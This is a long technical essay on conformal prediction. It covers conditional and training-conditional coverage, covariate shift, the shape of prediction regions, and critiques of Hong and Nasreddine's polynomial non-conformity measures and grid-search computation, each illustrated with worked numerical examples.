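*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose 95% predictions of a drug's effect could be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as they are right often enough for older patients. In general, a region can miss an entire group and still reach its target coverage if the group makes up at most a share α of the population.

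Average coverage can also fall when values of x with poor coverage become more common. If half of next year's flats are penthouses, the margin of 25 covers only 75% of all flats. This is called covariate shift, in which the distribution of x changes but the distribution of y given x does not. The 2019 paper "Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift" restores average coverage by weighting each old score by the ratio of its features' frequency in the new data to their frequency in the old data. Here penthouses get a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 and studios get 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. The margin rises to 40, which covers 80% of penthouses and 90% of flats overall.

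*KMM-CP* (2026) states that this repair works only if the relation between features and response stays the same and the new observations have features that could have occurred in the old data. Weighting therefore helps if the mix of flats changes, but not if prices rise.

*Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) finds that weighting generally worsens coverage given the training data, because a few heavily weighted scores can dominate the cutoff. It also proves that the shift itself makes some of this loss unavoidable. By a common rule of thumb, the weights in our example make 1,000 held-out flats only as informative as 640 unweighted ones.

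### Coverage given the training data

Even without a shift, coverage varies from sample to sample. Suppose the analyst uses the largest of 19 independent draws from a continuous distribution as a 95% upper bound. The share of the population below this bound is less than 90% exactly when all 19 draws come from the lowest 90% of the population, which has probability 0.9¹⁹, or 13.5%. The share is below 95% with probability 0.95¹⁹, or 38%. The average share over repeated samples is still 95%.

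An analyst can require a stronger guarantee, such as 95% confidence that at least 95% of future values will lie below the bound. If the bound is the largest value in the sample, the sample must then contain at least 59 draws, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. Bian and Barber (2022), in *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference*, trace this kind of two-part guarantee to the tolerance limits of Wilks in 1941 and Wald in 1943.

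Split conformal prediction offers a similar guarantee. With m held-out observations, the miss rate given the training data is at most

α + √(log(1/δ) / (2m))

with probability at least 1−δ, as Vovk proved in 2012. For m = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the added term is 0.039, so a nominal 90% region covers at least 86% of future responses for 95% of training sets. To reach 90% with the same confidence, the analyst can set α to 0.061 instead of 0.1. The guarantee works because the held-out scores are independent once the fit is fixed, so their quantiles settle near those of the population.

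This argument fails for full conformal prediction because every observation affects every other score. Bian and Barber show that the guarantee itself can also fail. For any distribution in which no single value of x has positive probability, they construct a symmetric fitting algorithm whose regions miss almost every future response for about a share α of training sets and cover almost every one for the rest. Average coverage is still about 1−α.

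Their construction works like a clock.

1. Divide the feature space into a large number of cells with equal probability, and number the cells like the hours on a clock face. Each observation moves the hand forward by the number of its cell.
2. To predict at x, start from the position of the hand after all n+1 observations and move it back by the number of x's own cell. If the hand lands in a fixed arc covering slightly less than a share α of the clock, predict an absurdly high value. Otherwise predict 0.
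3. For the new observation, moving the hand back cancels its own contribution, so the result depends only on the old data. For about a share α of training sets, the prediction is therefore absurd at every new x.
4. For the old observations, moving the hand back by their various cell numbers spreads it around the clock. Only about a share α of them get an absurd prediction, and the rest have ordinary residuals.
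5. In a bad training set, any ordinary response at the new x therefore has one of the largest residuals, so the region excludes it.

No one would use this algorithm, and the theorem shows only that no guarantee can hold for every symmetric algorithm. At α = 0.1, the bound on the probability of a bad training set, α − 6√(log n / n), is positive only with about 38,000 or more observations. But Bian and Barber report that in experiments, coverage can also vary widely between training sets when small changes to the data substantially alter the fit.

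The same negative result applies to the jackknife+, a method that combines n leave-one-out fits. For CV+, a version that uses a few large folds, the miss rate provably stays below roughly 2α for most training sets.

### Stable scores

The guarantee holds again if the fit does not depend too much on individual observations. *Algorithmic stability implies training-conditional coverage for distribution-free prediction methods* (2023) proves this for full conformal prediction and the jackknife+ when predictions barely change after a large number m of the n observations are replaced or removed. *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds for Uniformly Stable Learning Algorithms* (2024) gives bounds that tighten faster as the sample size grows, under a different stability condition.

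Amann gives a simple condition called stability. A non-conformity measure is stable if removing one old observation changes the new observation's score by an amount that tends to zero in probability as n grows. The distance from a sample mean is stable if the data have a finite variance, because removing yₙ moves the mean by (yₙ − m)/n, where m is the mean of the other n−1 values. The clock algorithm is unstable because removing one observation can move the hand to any position.

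In small samples, removing one observation can change even a sensible fit a lot. In the four-observation example, removing (2, 5) lowers the slope from 2 to 10/6 and the prediction at x = 3 from 6 to 5.

Amann's theorem assumes that the observations are independent and that the scores do not grow without limit as n increases. The analyst widens the region slightly by adding any fixed δ > 0 to the score cutoff. If the scores are also stable, the miss rate given the training data exceeds α by more than any fixed amount with a probability that tends to zero. This holds for all α at once, so the analyst may choose α after looking at the training data. Under a further continuity condition, the region doesn't need widening, and its coverage given the training data approaches 1−α.

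Stability depends on the distribution of the data as well as on the measure, so these results need stronger assumptions than conformal prediction usually needs. The added assumptions are mild for least squares with few features and well-behaved data. If a flexible model changes markedly when one observation is removed, an analyst who needs coverage given the training data is safer with a held-out set.

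### Why coverage at every x is impossible without assumptions

A stronger guarantee would be coverage of at least 1−α at every x, for every distribution of independent observations. Any method that achieves this must produce regions of infinite average length at every x that has zero probability of occurring exactly. Vovk published this result in 2012, and Lei and Larry Wasserman published a version in 2014. Tibshirani and colleagues give a short proof based on a 1955 theorem about tests.

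1. Pick a value x₀ with probability zero, such as a floor area of exactly 61.37 square metres.
2. Invent a second distribution that agrees with the true one everywhere except at x₀. There, let the response be equally likely to lie anywhere between −L and L.
3. The old observations almost surely do not include x₀, so they have the same distribution in both cases. So does the region that the method produces at x₀.
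4. Under the invented distribution, the region must contain the response at x₀ with probability at least 1−α. The response is spread evenly over an interval of length 2L, so the region must contain at least a share 1−α of that interval on average.
5. The average length at x₀ is therefore at least 2L(1−α) under the true distribution as well. Since L can be as large as we like, the average length is infinite.

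If prices could only lie between 0 and 1 million, the same argument would give an average length of at least 900,000 at the 90% level. A method that ignores the data can match this average by reporting the whole range 90% of the time and an empty set otherwise.

The proof requires that x₀ be absent from the old data and that no assumption link the response at x₀ to those data. It fails if x is a number of rooms, because each value recurs, or if the analyst restricts the possible distributions. For example, the textbook interval for a linear model with normal errors has exact coverage at every x, because the model assumes that the response at x₀ follows the same line and has the same variance as the rest. Under the milder assumption that the distribution of y changes smoothly with x, methods that rely on nearby observations can approach the target coverage at every x as the sample grows.

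Barber and colleagues ask whether a weaker guarantee is achievable, namely coverage of at least 1−α in every group of feature values that makes up at least a share δ of the population. One way to achieve this is to raise the average coverage to 1−αδ. Even if all the misses fell in a single group of share δ, its miss rate would be at most αδ/δ = α. With this method, 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population requires 99.5% regions.

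They then prove that no method can do substantially better without assumptions. Their lower bound on average length matches the average length of the shortest regions with average coverage of about 1−αδ, apart from a refinement that allows some regions to be empty. The problem is difficult because the groups can be arbitrary, so coverage must hold even for a group assembled from unrelated patients.

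### Local scaling, groups and weaker targets

Each available remedy relies on a good estimate, guarantees coverage only for chosen groups, or controls only a summary of coverage over x.

Local scaling uses normalised residuals or a quantile measure to make the interval wider where prediction is harder. If the analyst divides the errors in the flats example by the correct scales, 10 and 50, a cutoff of 0.9 gives margins of 9 for studios and 45 for penthouses, and coverage is 90% for both. Coverage within each group depends on the estimated scales, however. If the analyst estimates the penthouse scale as 30 instead of 50, average coverage is still 90%, but penthouse coverage falls to 59%.

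Even correct scaling can conflict with the aim of short regions. The table compares rules for the same flats, with margins in thousands.

| Rule | Studio margin | Penthouse margin | Average margin | Studio coverage | Penthouse coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One margin, 90% on average | 25 | 25 | 25 | 100% | 50% |
| Correct scaling, 90% on average | 9 | 45 | 16.2 | 90% | 90% |
| Shortest regions, 90% on average | 10 | 25 | 13 | 100% | 50% |
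| One margin, 98% on average | 45 | 45 | 45 | 100% | 90% |

The shortest rule covers all the studios, where each unit of width captures more of the probability, and uses narrower intervals for the penthouses. Tibshirani and colleagues show the same trade-off in a simulation with 500 observations and normal errors whose spread grows with x. Intervals based on normalised residuals were on average about 12.5% wider than those based on the optimal density score, but the density-score intervals covered the response less often where the noise was large. An analyst must decide whether equal reliability across x is worth the extra width. The last row of the table shows how much wider the intervals become when the average coverage is raised enough to protect every group that makes up a fifth of the flats.

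If the important groups are known in advance, the analyst can compare each candidate only with old observations from its own group. The observations within a group are exchangeable, so the coverage theorem applies to each group separately. In the example, this gives the same margins as correct scaling, without estimating a scale. However, each group must be large enough, because a finite interval based on absolute residuals at the 90% level requires at least nine old observations. A total of 40 flats would typically include only eight penthouses, so the region for a new penthouse would be the whole line.

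When groups overlap, as when a flat belongs to both a price band and a district, a split method by Barber and colleagues computes a margin for each sufficiently large group and uses the largest margin among the groups that contain x. How well this works depends on the richness of the collection of groups, measured by its Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, which is the largest number of points that the groups can separate in every possible way. This dimension is d + 1 for balls in d dimensions, which represent neighbourhoods of similar patients. If the dimension is small compared with δm/(log m)², where m is the number of held-out observations, the intervals are close to the best of their kind. If the groups can separate almost every set of 2n + 2 points, the task is as hard as guaranteeing coverage for all possible groups, at least for methods that must be valid for all exchangeable data.

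Another approach replaces coverage at every x with a set of weighted averages. Score each prediction 1 if the region contains the response and 0 if it doesn't, then subtract the target coverage rate. If coverage were exact at every x, this difference would average to zero under every weighting of the features. *Shape-Adaptive Conditional Calibration for Conformal Prediction via Minimax Optimization* (2026) credits Isaac Gibbs and colleagues with a method that requires this only for a chosen family of weightings. For example, a weighting that is 1 for penthouses and 0 for studios gives coverage within the penthouse group, and smoother weightings can do the same for regions of the feature space without sharp boundaries.

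Researchers have also changed how they summarise local failures. *A Unified Theory of Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction with Applications* (2026) bounds the average absolute gap between local coverage and 1−α. With a single margin of 25, the gap is 10 percentage points for studios and 40 for penthouses, or 16 on average. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) treats conditional coverage as a function of x and controls its Lᵏ norm, an average based on k-th powers. For k = 2, miss rates of 0% for studios and 50% for penthouses have a root mean square of 22%, compared with 10% if both groups miss equally often, even though the ordinary average is 10% in both cases.

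## When the region is an interval

The definition of a conformal region allows gaps between its candidate values. Gaps can be useful, for example when an estimated density has two peaks. But a region can also have gaps when the data show none, because the candidate value affects the scores of the old observations.

### A region in three pieces

In the four-observation example, moving the new observation to x = 6 makes the 80% region based on included residuals the whole line. At a lower level, the region can break up instead. With the candidate written as 12 + d, where 12 is the prediction, the five included residuals are

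|46 + 6d|, |46 − 6d|, |46 + 12d|, |46 − 12d| and |10d|, each divided by 46.

The last of these is the candidate's own score. Counting how many of the five are at least as large gives the plausibility:

| Distance of the candidate from 12 | pl(y) |
|---|---|
| up to 2.09 | 1 |
| 2.09 to 2.88 | 4/5 |
| 2.88 to 11.5 | 3/5 |
| 11.5 to 23 | 2/5 |
| 23 or more | 3/5 |

At α = 0.4, the region therefore consists of all values up to −11, the interval [0.5, 23.5], and all values from 35 up. It excludes 30 but includes one million.

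A candidate of 35 raises the slope from 2 to 5. The line then predicts 30 at x = 6, so the candidate's residual is 5. At x = 2 the line predicts 10, so the residual of the old observation (2, 5) is also 5 in absolute value. Above 35, each extra unit in the candidate adds 12/46 to the old observation's absolute residual but only 10/46 to the candidate's. The old observation therefore has a larger absolute residual than the candidate, and the plausibility rises again.

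Deleted residuals give the single interval [10.82, 13.18] at the same level. The candidate's score is then |d|, which grows by 1 per unit, while no old score grows by more than 12/42. Studentised residuals give [8.98, 15.02]. All three regions have the same 60% coverage guarantee. An analyst can always fill the gaps in a broken region without losing coverage, but here that would give the whole line.

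### How much leverage an interval can tolerate

In least squares, raising the candidate by 1 raises its signed included residual by 1 − h, where h is its leverage, and changes the fitted value at each old observation i by some amount gᵢ. If |gᵢ| is less than 1 − h for every i, the region is an interval at every level. This is because each old observation scores at least as high as the candidate for candidates in a single interval, and all these intervals contain the ordinary prediction, where the candidate scores 0. The number of intervals containing the candidate therefore cannot increase as the candidate moves away from that prediction.

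A leverage h below 1/2 is enough to ensure this. The squares of all the movements, including the candidate's own, add up to h, so |gᵢ| is at most √(h(1 − h)). This bound is smaller than 1 − h when h is below 1/2. The leverage was 9/19, or 0.47, with the new observation at x = 3, but it is 36/46, or 0.78, at x = 6.

*Nonparametric predictive distributions based on conformal prediction* (Vovk, Shen and colleagues, 2018) gives the same limit for signed residuals, where the plausibility should move in only one direction as the candidate rises. To guarantee this, the new observation's leverage must be below 1/2 with included residuals, and every old observation's leverage must be below 1/2 with deleted residuals. The paper also proves that 1/2 cannot be replaced by a larger constant in either case.

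Deletion can therefore also split a region into separate pieces. If we add (10, 22) to the four observations and move the new x back to 3, the added observation has leverage 100/119, and the 80% region based on deleted residuals is the whole line except between 8.03 and 8.51.

Absolute studentised residuals from least squares always give an interval, whatever the leverages. In any such fit, gᵢ² is at most (1 − hᵢ)(1 − h), where hᵢ is the leverage of observation i. An old studentised residual therefore never grows faster than the candidate's, and the argument above applies.

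### Monotonic measures and monotonic plausibility

Hong and Nasreddine call a non-conformity measure monotonically increasing if raising y never lowers M(B, (x, y)) with the bag B and the features x fixed. It is monotonically decreasing if raising y never raises M, and monotonic if it is either. The signed residual y − f̂(x), with f̂ fitted to B, is monotonically increasing. The absolute residual is neither, because it falls until y reaches the prediction and then rises.

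The plausibility function is monotonic if pl(y) never rises, or never falls, as y increases. If it never rises, every region is one-sided and contains all candidates up to some limit.

The first property does not guarantee the second, though Hong and Nasreddine report that some colleagues expect it to. Raising the candidate also changes the old scores, and the definition does not restrict how they change.

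Vovk (2017), in *Universally consistent predictive distributions*, closes this gap with a stricter definition. The measure must increase with the response it scores and decrease with every response in the bag. Raising the candidate then never lowers its own score or raises the others, so pl never rises. It is also enough that the candidate's score minus each old score never falls as the candidate rises, a weaker condition that Vovk, Shen and colleagues use for least squares.

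Vovk gives the signed distance from the nearest neighbour's response as an example of a measure that meets the stricter definition. We can apply it to the five flats with 1 to 5 rooms, which sold for 17, 19, 31, 33 and 35, to predict the price y of a six-room flat. If two neighbours are equally near, we average their prices.

| Rooms | Predicted from nearest neighbours | Score | Scores at least as high as the candidate if |
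|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | −2 | y ≤ 33 |
| 2 | 24 | −5 | y ≤ 30 |
| 3 | 26 | 5 | y ≤ 40 |
| 4 | 33 | 0 | y ≤ 35 |
| 5 | (33 + y)/2 | 18.5 − y/2 | y ≤ 35.67 |
| 6 (new) | 35 | y − 35 | always |

The 80% region contains every price up to 40. The measure M(B, y) = y, which ignores the number of rooms, would give an upper limit of 35, the highest price so far. A monotonic measure can therefore use the features and still give a one-sided region that the analyst can work out in a few lines.

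In split conformal prediction, the candidate response cannot affect the held-out scores, so it is enough for the measure to increase with the response of the example being scored. *Retrieving predictive densities from conformal predictive distributions* (2026) states that split scores produce a proper predictive distribution exactly when the measure is both monotonic and balanced, where balance is a requirement on the range of scores the measure can reach.

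### Nine questions about monotonicity

Hong and Nasreddine ask how these properties relate to the shape of the region and to whether an analyst can determine it exactly, without testing infinitely many candidates. They also use a third property, which we can call the shift property. It holds if the score of each old observation is at least as large as the candidate's exactly when y ≤ yᵢ + sᵢ, where the shift sᵢ depends only on the features. (The inequality may also be reversed, as long as it is reversed for every observation.) The shift property makes the region one-sided, and the analyst can read its limit off the sorted values of yᵢ + sᵢ.

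The order below is that of the March 2026 revision. The first version, from October 2025, arranged the questions differently.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| I. Does a monotonic M imply the shift property? | No |
| II. Does the shift property imply a monotonic M? | No |
| III. Must M be monotonic for the region to be an interval? | No |
| IV. Does a monotonic M make the region an interval? | No |
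| V. Must M be monotonic for the region to be exactly determinable? | No |
| VI. Does an interval require the shift property? | No |
| VII. Does a one-sided region require a monotonic pl? | Yes |
| VIII. Does exact determination require the shift property? | No |
| IX. Does exact determination require a monotonic pl? | No |

If the analyst adds to M a quantity computed from the whole augmented data set, such as the sum of all n+1 squared responses, every score changes by the same amount and the region stays the same. But M may become monotone or stop being monotone, so the monotonicity of M alone cannot determine the region's shape.

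The counterexample for question IV is a measure that adds y to the sum of the squared responses in the bag. (It also contains a sum of features that is the same for all n+1 observations, so we can ignore it.) With the bag fixed, M increases with y. But the squares in the bag equal the total of all the squares minus the observation's own, so

M = total + y − y² = total + 1/4 − (y − 1/2)².

All the scores share the same total, so an observation's score is highest when its response is 1/2 and falls as the response moves away from 1/2 in either direction. An old observation scores at least as high as the candidate exactly when its response is at least as close to 1/2, so the region contains the candidates far from 1/2 and excludes those near it.

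For the old responses 1, 3, 3 and 5, the distances from 1/2 are 0.5, 2.5, 2.5 and 4.5. The 80% region contains every candidate at least 0.5 away from 1/2, meaning all values that are 0 or less or 1 or more. At the 60% level, the region leaves out a wider gap, between −2 and 3. The region is valid and the analyst knows it exactly, even though the plausibility function pl first falls and then rises. This example also settles question IX.

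Adding the observation's own square to this measure gives the opposite result. M is then the sum of the squares in the bag plus y² + y, which falls until y = −1/2 and rises afterwards, so M is not monotonic. But the squares now add up to the same total for every observation, so only the y term affects their ranking. The region is therefore the interval of all values up to one of the sorted old responses. This answers questions II, III and V.

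For the remaining negative answers, Hong and Nasreddine add the smallest response in the bag to y. In the augmented data, the two smallest responses get equal scores, and the others rank in their usual order. With old responses 1, 3, 3 and 5, the smallest one scores at least as high as the candidate for every y up to 3, instead of only up to 1. The limit for one observation depends on the response of another. This violates the shift property, but the region is still one-sided and easy to find.

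The region can also be found exactly for a measure whose y-dependent part is exp(max{0, y}⁸) + max{0, y}. This expression is constant for negative y and strictly increasing for positive y, so comparing two scores amounts to comparing max{0, y} with max{0, yᵢ}. The region is therefore everything up to a sorted old response, or up to 0 if that response is negative. Hong and Nasreddine offer this measure as an example for which they know no method of finding the region exactly, because the inequality between two such scores has no known closed-form solution, but the simpler comparison makes solving that inequality unnecessary.

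### One-sided regions at one level and at every level

Only question VII has a positive answer, which holds if the region is one-sided at every level, but not if it is only known to be one-sided at a single level. Suppose there are no features, the old responses are again 1, 3, 3 and 5, and the measure is a fixed function of y that equals y if y is zero or positive, and the smaller of −y and 4 if y is negative. The 80% region contains all candidates that score at most 5, which are all values up to 5. The 60% region contains those that score at most 3, which are the values from −3 to 3. The 80% region is one-sided although pl rises and then falls.

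Hong and Nasreddine's proof also has a gap. They infer that a plausibility function that is not monotonically increasing has a peak, meaning three candidates a < b < c with pl(b) above both pl(a) and pl(c). A level below pl(b) but above the other two values then gives a region that contains b but neither a nor c, so the region can't be one-sided. But a decreasing function is not increasing either, and it has no peak. The proof should start from a function that is neither increasing nor decreasing. Such a function has a peak or a dip, where pl(b) is below both pl(a) and pl(c), and they do not mention dips.

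If pl dips at a point b between a and c, setting α = pl(b) gives a region that contains a and c but not b, so the region is not an interval. With this missing case added, the region at every level is one-sided, empty, or the whole line exactly when pl is monotonic.

By the same reasoning, the regions are intervals at every level exactly when pl never falls and then rises again. This criterion matters more for two-sided prediction. In the example with x = 6, pl drops to 2/5 and then returns to 3/5, so at some levels the region is not an interval.

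### A measure for insurance claims

Hong and Nasreddine address these difficulties with a family of simple polynomial measures, which grew out of earlier work on insurance. An insurer needs an upper limit for a claim that cannot be negative, so the region should have the form [0, b). Hong (2025), in *Conformal prediction of future insurance claims in the regression problem*, proposes a measure that guarantees this shape. The measure is an observation's adjusted response, u = y − S/n, minus the sum of the adjusted responses in the bag, where S is the sum of the observation's features.

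That sum equals the total over all n+1 observations minus u, so M = 2u − total, and the scores rank the observations by u. An old observation scores at least as high as the candidate when

y ≤ yᵢ + (Sₙ₊₁ − Sᵢ)/n.

The upper limit is one of the sorted values on the right. The analyst does not need to fit a model or tune a constant, and the coverage guarantee applies to the computed limit itself.

Dividing by n makes the features matter less as the sample grows. Hong applies the measure to 22,036 settled injury claims, with features such as injury codes, the month of the accident and whether the claimant had a lawyer. The sums of these features differ by at most about 430 between any two claims, so the features can move the limit by at most about 430/22,036, or two cents, on claims that average 38,367 dollars. The reported limits of 85,333 dollars at the 90% level, 148,993 at 95% and 544,093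 at 99.5% are in effect what an analyst would get by sorting the claims by amount and ignoring the features.

Hong suggests that an insurer could set its capital for this line of business at 544,093 to comply with Solvency II, the European Union's insurance rules, which use a 99.5% standard. But the limit applies to only the next claim, and the capital has to cover losses over a whole year.

In three simulations with 200 observations and 2,000 repetitions, Hong compared the 99.5% limits with those from gamma regression, a standard model for positive responses, and from a random forest. The forest's margin came from its residuals on the training data. The table gives coverage, followed by average length relative to the true 99.5% quantile of the claims.

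| Simulated claims | Hong's measure | Gamma regression | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature, gamma distribution | 99.50%, 1.08 | 99.75%, 1.11 | 98.10%, 0.31 |
| One feature, heavy-tailed | 99.60%, 1.13 | 57.80%, 0.07 | 98.80%, 0.31 |
| Three features | 99.65%, 1.74 | 70.20%, 0.28 | 98.80%, 0.55 |

Only Hong's measure reached the target in every row, which the theory guarantees. The lengths are less impressive than they look, because the benchmark quantile also ignores the features. In the first simulation, the response is the feature plus a very small error. An analyst who knew this could set the upper limit at the feature plus the 99.5% quantile of the error, and that limit would average less than half the benchmark.

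### One-sided limits from the polynomial family

Hong and Nasreddine's general measure has five constants:

M(B, z) = β₂y² + β₁y + γS + Σ(ηyᵢ − δSᵢ),

where the sum runs over the bag. For an upper limit they set β₂ = 0 and β₁ = 1. Replacing each sum over the bag by the total minus the observation's own term gives

M = (1 − η)y + (γ + δ)S + total.

If η is below 1, dividing by 1 − η shows that the scores rank the observations by y + cS, where c = (γ + δ)/(1 − η). An old observation scores at least as high as the candidate when the candidate's y is at most aᵢ = yᵢ + c(Sᵢ − Sₙ₊₁). The five constants therefore reduce to one number, c, and the measure is equivalent to the signed residual from the fixed function −cS. In the four-observation example with the new x at 3, c = −2 gives aᵢ values of 5, 7, 5 and 7, so the 80% region is every y up to 7.

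To find the correct limit in general, let j be (n+1)α rounded down. A candidate is in the region if at least j old observations score as high as it does, so the upper limit is the (n+1−j)-th smallest aᵢ. The October 2025 version uses the index (n+1)(1−α) rounded down, plus 1, capped at n. This index is correct unless (n+1)α is a whole number, when it can be one too high and make the region slightly too large. That version also contains the false claim that the region is the whole line when j = 1. For the 19 counts by Czuber's students, j is exactly 1, but the 95% upper bound is 22. The revision corrects this claim.

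The lower limit has two more serious errors. It should be the j-th smallest value, but the printed index, n + 1 − ⌊(n+1)(1−α)⌋, is one too high unless (n+1)α is a whole number. With n = 100 and α = 0.1, the printed formula selects the 11th smallest value instead of the 10th. Coverage without ties is then 90/101, or 89.1%, below the 90% target.

The second error is in the shift. For a lower limit, β₁ is −1, and the terms in y add up to −(1 + η)y. The values to sort are therefore yᵢ + (γ + δ)(Sₙ₊₁ − Sᵢ)/(1 + η), but the printed theorem has 1 − η in the denominator. Since the theorem also requires η > 1, the printed shift has the wrong sign. With the right index, the printed limit would still be valid for constants fixed in advance, because it belongs to another measure in the same family. However, it would adjust for the features in the opposite direction.

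### The two-sided region

For a bounded interval, Hong and Nasreddine set β₂ = 1, β₁ = 0, γ = −1 and η = 0. The same replacement gives

M = y² + (δ − 1)S + total.

An old observation scores at least as high as the candidate when y² ≤ bᵢ, where

bᵢ = yᵢ² + (1 − δ)(Sₙ₊₁ − Sᵢ).

Plausibility depends on the candidate y only through y², so y and −y are always equally plausible. Let b be the (n+1−j)-th smallest bᵢ. The region is the interval from −√b to √b if b is nonnegative, and empty otherwise.

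The printed theorem instead gives an asymmetric interval. With n = 100, α = 0.1 and aᵢ = √bᵢ, it runs from minus the 10th smallest aᵢ to plus the 91st. The upper end is correct, but the lower end should be minus the 91st. The mistake is in the proof, which pairs lower ends that are small in magnitude with large upper ends, then treats the intervals as nested even though both ends move to the right from one interval to the next.

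The printed interval can be far too short. Suppose the responses are symmetric around zero and δ = 1, so the features drop out. A new response is equally likely to be positive or negative. If it is positive, it is below the upper end with probability 91/101. If it is negative, it is above the lower end with probability 10/101. The coverage is the average of these two probabilities, exactly 50% instead of 90%. Hong and Nasreddine report that all their simulated intervals reached the target coverage, including a case with symmetric responses, so their code presumably used a different interval from the printed one.

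### Choosing δ from the data

Hong and Nasreddine choose δ to make every bᵢ positive. Let Dᵢ = Sₙ₊₁ − Sᵢ. For every bᵢ to be nonnegative, δ − 1 must be at least yᵢ²/Dᵢ for each observation with negative Dᵢ, and at most yᵢ²/Dᵢ for each observation with positive Dᵢ. The printed condition swaps these two groups. If both groups contain observations and the responses are nonzero, no δ satisfies the printed condition, because δ − 1 would have to be at least some positive number and at most some negative one.

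Even if the groups aren't swapped, this choice undermines the coverage proof because δ depends on the old responses but not on the candidate. Scoring the 19 counts by their distance from the midpoint of the old values had the same flaw.

Coverage can fall below the stated level, as an example with one old observation shows. Suppose the analyst moves δ three quarters of the way from 1 to the limit that this observation sets. Then b₁ = y₁²/4, and the 50% region runs from −|y₁|/2 to |y₁|/2. If the absolute responses are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the region contains the new response with probability 1/4.

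With many observations, the damage is likely to be smaller if δ stays within the correct range. When the responses are scattered around zero, some yᵢ² are tiny, so the range shrinks towards δ = 1, where the features have no effect on the region. The condition is also unnecessary, because the derivation above works for any δ. An analyst who fixes δ in advance keeps the coverage guarantee, although a region may occasionally be empty.

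### Simulated lengths

Hong and Nasreddine compared their measures with split conformal prediction based on a least-squares fit, using n = 100, a 90% level and 3,000 repetitions. In the first simulation, the response was the sum of two normal features and an error. The two-sided interval had an average length of 6.16 with the quadratic measure and 2.18 with the split method.

The two features alone give the response a variance of 3, so an interval computed without them would need a length of at least 2 × 1.645 × √3, or 5.7, to cover 90% of responses. Using the features therefore shortened the quadratic measure's intervals little or not at all, although the features explain most of the variation.

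The comparison also included a third method, from *A new strategy for finite-sample valid prediction of future insurance claims* (Hong, 2026). The analyst picks any function h before seeing the data, sorts the differences yᵢ − h(xᵢ), and adds h(xₙ₊₁) to the chosen limits. In the second simulation, the response is a cubic polynomial of three features. In the third, it is X₁ − X₂ + exp(X₃) minus an error, where X₁ is heavy-tailed.

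| Simulation and type of region | Polynomial measure | Split, least squares | Fixed function h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second, average upper limit | 9.14 | 10.11 | 9.14 |
| Second, average lower limit | −61.19 | −48.21 | −68.12 |
| Second, average two-sided length | 118.41 | 99.30 | 132.29 |
| Third, average upper limit | 7.22 | 7.47 | 7.31 |
| Third, average lower limit | −7.59 | −7.69 | −7.83 |
| Third, average two-sided length | 18.17 | 21.78 | 19.84 |

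Coverage was between 90% and 92% throughout. The polynomial measure did best in the third simulation, where its two-sided intervals were 17% shorter than the split method's. Hong and Nasreddine conclude that no method is superior in general, and that theirs can work well when the relation between features and response is complicated.

The third simulation is a weak test of that claim. Under its distribution for X₃, exp(X₃) has infinite variance, and least squares is very sensitive to extreme values. The split method could have used a median or a pair of quantiles instead of a least-squares line, so the 17% reflects the choice of fit as much as the polynomial measure.

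Hong and Nasreddine also argue against aiming for the shortest interval, because no valid interval has the shortest average length for all distributions. Their proof makes the responses less and less spread out, so that the interval between two sorted responses becomes shorter than any fixed length. This rules out a single smallest length across all distributions, but on any one distribution, one method's intervals can still be much shorter than another's. In the first simulation, for example, the lengths are 2.18 and 6.16.

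### What an exact shape costs

With the quadratic measure, the prediction region is always an interval centred on zero, and the features can affect only its length. In the four-observation example with the new x at 3, setting δ = 1 gives an 80% region of [−5, 5], which excludes the ordinary prediction of 6. Setting δ = −10 widens it to [−6, 6]. Deleted residuals give [3.89, 8.11], which is centred on the prediction and about a third as long as [−6, 6]. For prices or insurance claims, which can't be negative, the lower half of the quadratic measure's interval is useless, so the interval provides only an upper limit.

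With the linear measures, the region depends on the features only through their unweighted sum. An analyst who adds a flat's floor area in square metres to its age in years gives both the same weight, and measuring the area in square feet would change the region. Hong's fixed function h is more flexible and just as easy to compute. If h is fitted to earlier data, the absolute difference |y − h(x)| gives an interval centred on the prediction h(x). Split conformal prediction does the same with an h fitted to a separate part of the sample.

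An analyst who wants to use all the data for the fit can use absolute studentised residuals from least squares, which give an interval at every level that follows the fitted line. The polynomial measures are an option when the analyst needs a one-sided limit that anyone can check with a sorted list, and had a reason for the weight on the features before seeing the data.

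## Computing the region

The full conformal region depends on the plausibility of every real number, and computing each plausibility can require many fits. With deleted residuals, testing one candidate value takes n+1 fits, although the fit that leaves out the candidate is the same for all candidates. With 1,000 observations, testing 100 candidates therefore takes about 100,000 fits, and the next flat needs new fits because its features differ. Algebra reduces this work to sorting a list for some models, but for others the analyst has to accept an approximation, a wider region or a weaker guarantee.

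### Why a grid of candidates is not enough

Analysts commonly test a grid of evenly spaced candidate values and extend each accepted value by the grid spacing on both sides. Hong and Nasreddine object that the coverage theorem applies to the conformal region, not to the set this search returns. Chen, Chun and Barber (2017) note in *Discretized conformal prediction for efficient distribution-free inference* that the search can miss a value in the region if it rejects the grid points on either side.

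A grid search can miss a region that is a single short interval, because the interval can fall between two grid points, although they say that this can happen only if the region has several pieces. In the four-observation example with the new x at 3, the 80% region based on deleted residuals is [3.89, 8.11]. A grid of −3, 3, 9 and 15 contains no point of this interval, so the search returns an empty set. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, coverage fell below the target for this reason when the grid was coarse, especially with the larger sample, where the residuals were small compared with the grid spacing.

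A grid that covers only the range of the observed responses can also reduce coverage, by at most 2/(n+1), the largest possible probability that the new response falls outside that range. This bound is 0.2 percentage points for 1,000 observations but 40 points for four. In the example, the old responses lie between 1 and 5, so the grid would exclude even the ordinary prediction of 6.

### Rounding the responses

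Chen and colleagues restore the guarantee by treating all n+1 responses alike. In their simpler algorithm, the analyst rounds every observed response to a fixed grid, applies full conformal prediction to the rounded data and tests only grid values as candidates. The final region contains every number that rounds to an accepted grid value. Rounding each response by the same rule keeps the data exchangeable, so the region covers the new response with probability at least 1−α, however coarse the grid is.

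Unless it is empty, this region is at least as wide as a grid cell. The other algorithm fits the model to rounded responses but computes the residuals from the original ones. The fit depends on the candidate only through its rounded value, so the model needs to be fitted only once per cell. Within each cell, the analyst keeps the candidates whose residual is small enough. These residuals still define a symmetric non-conformity measure, so the coverage theorem applies directly.

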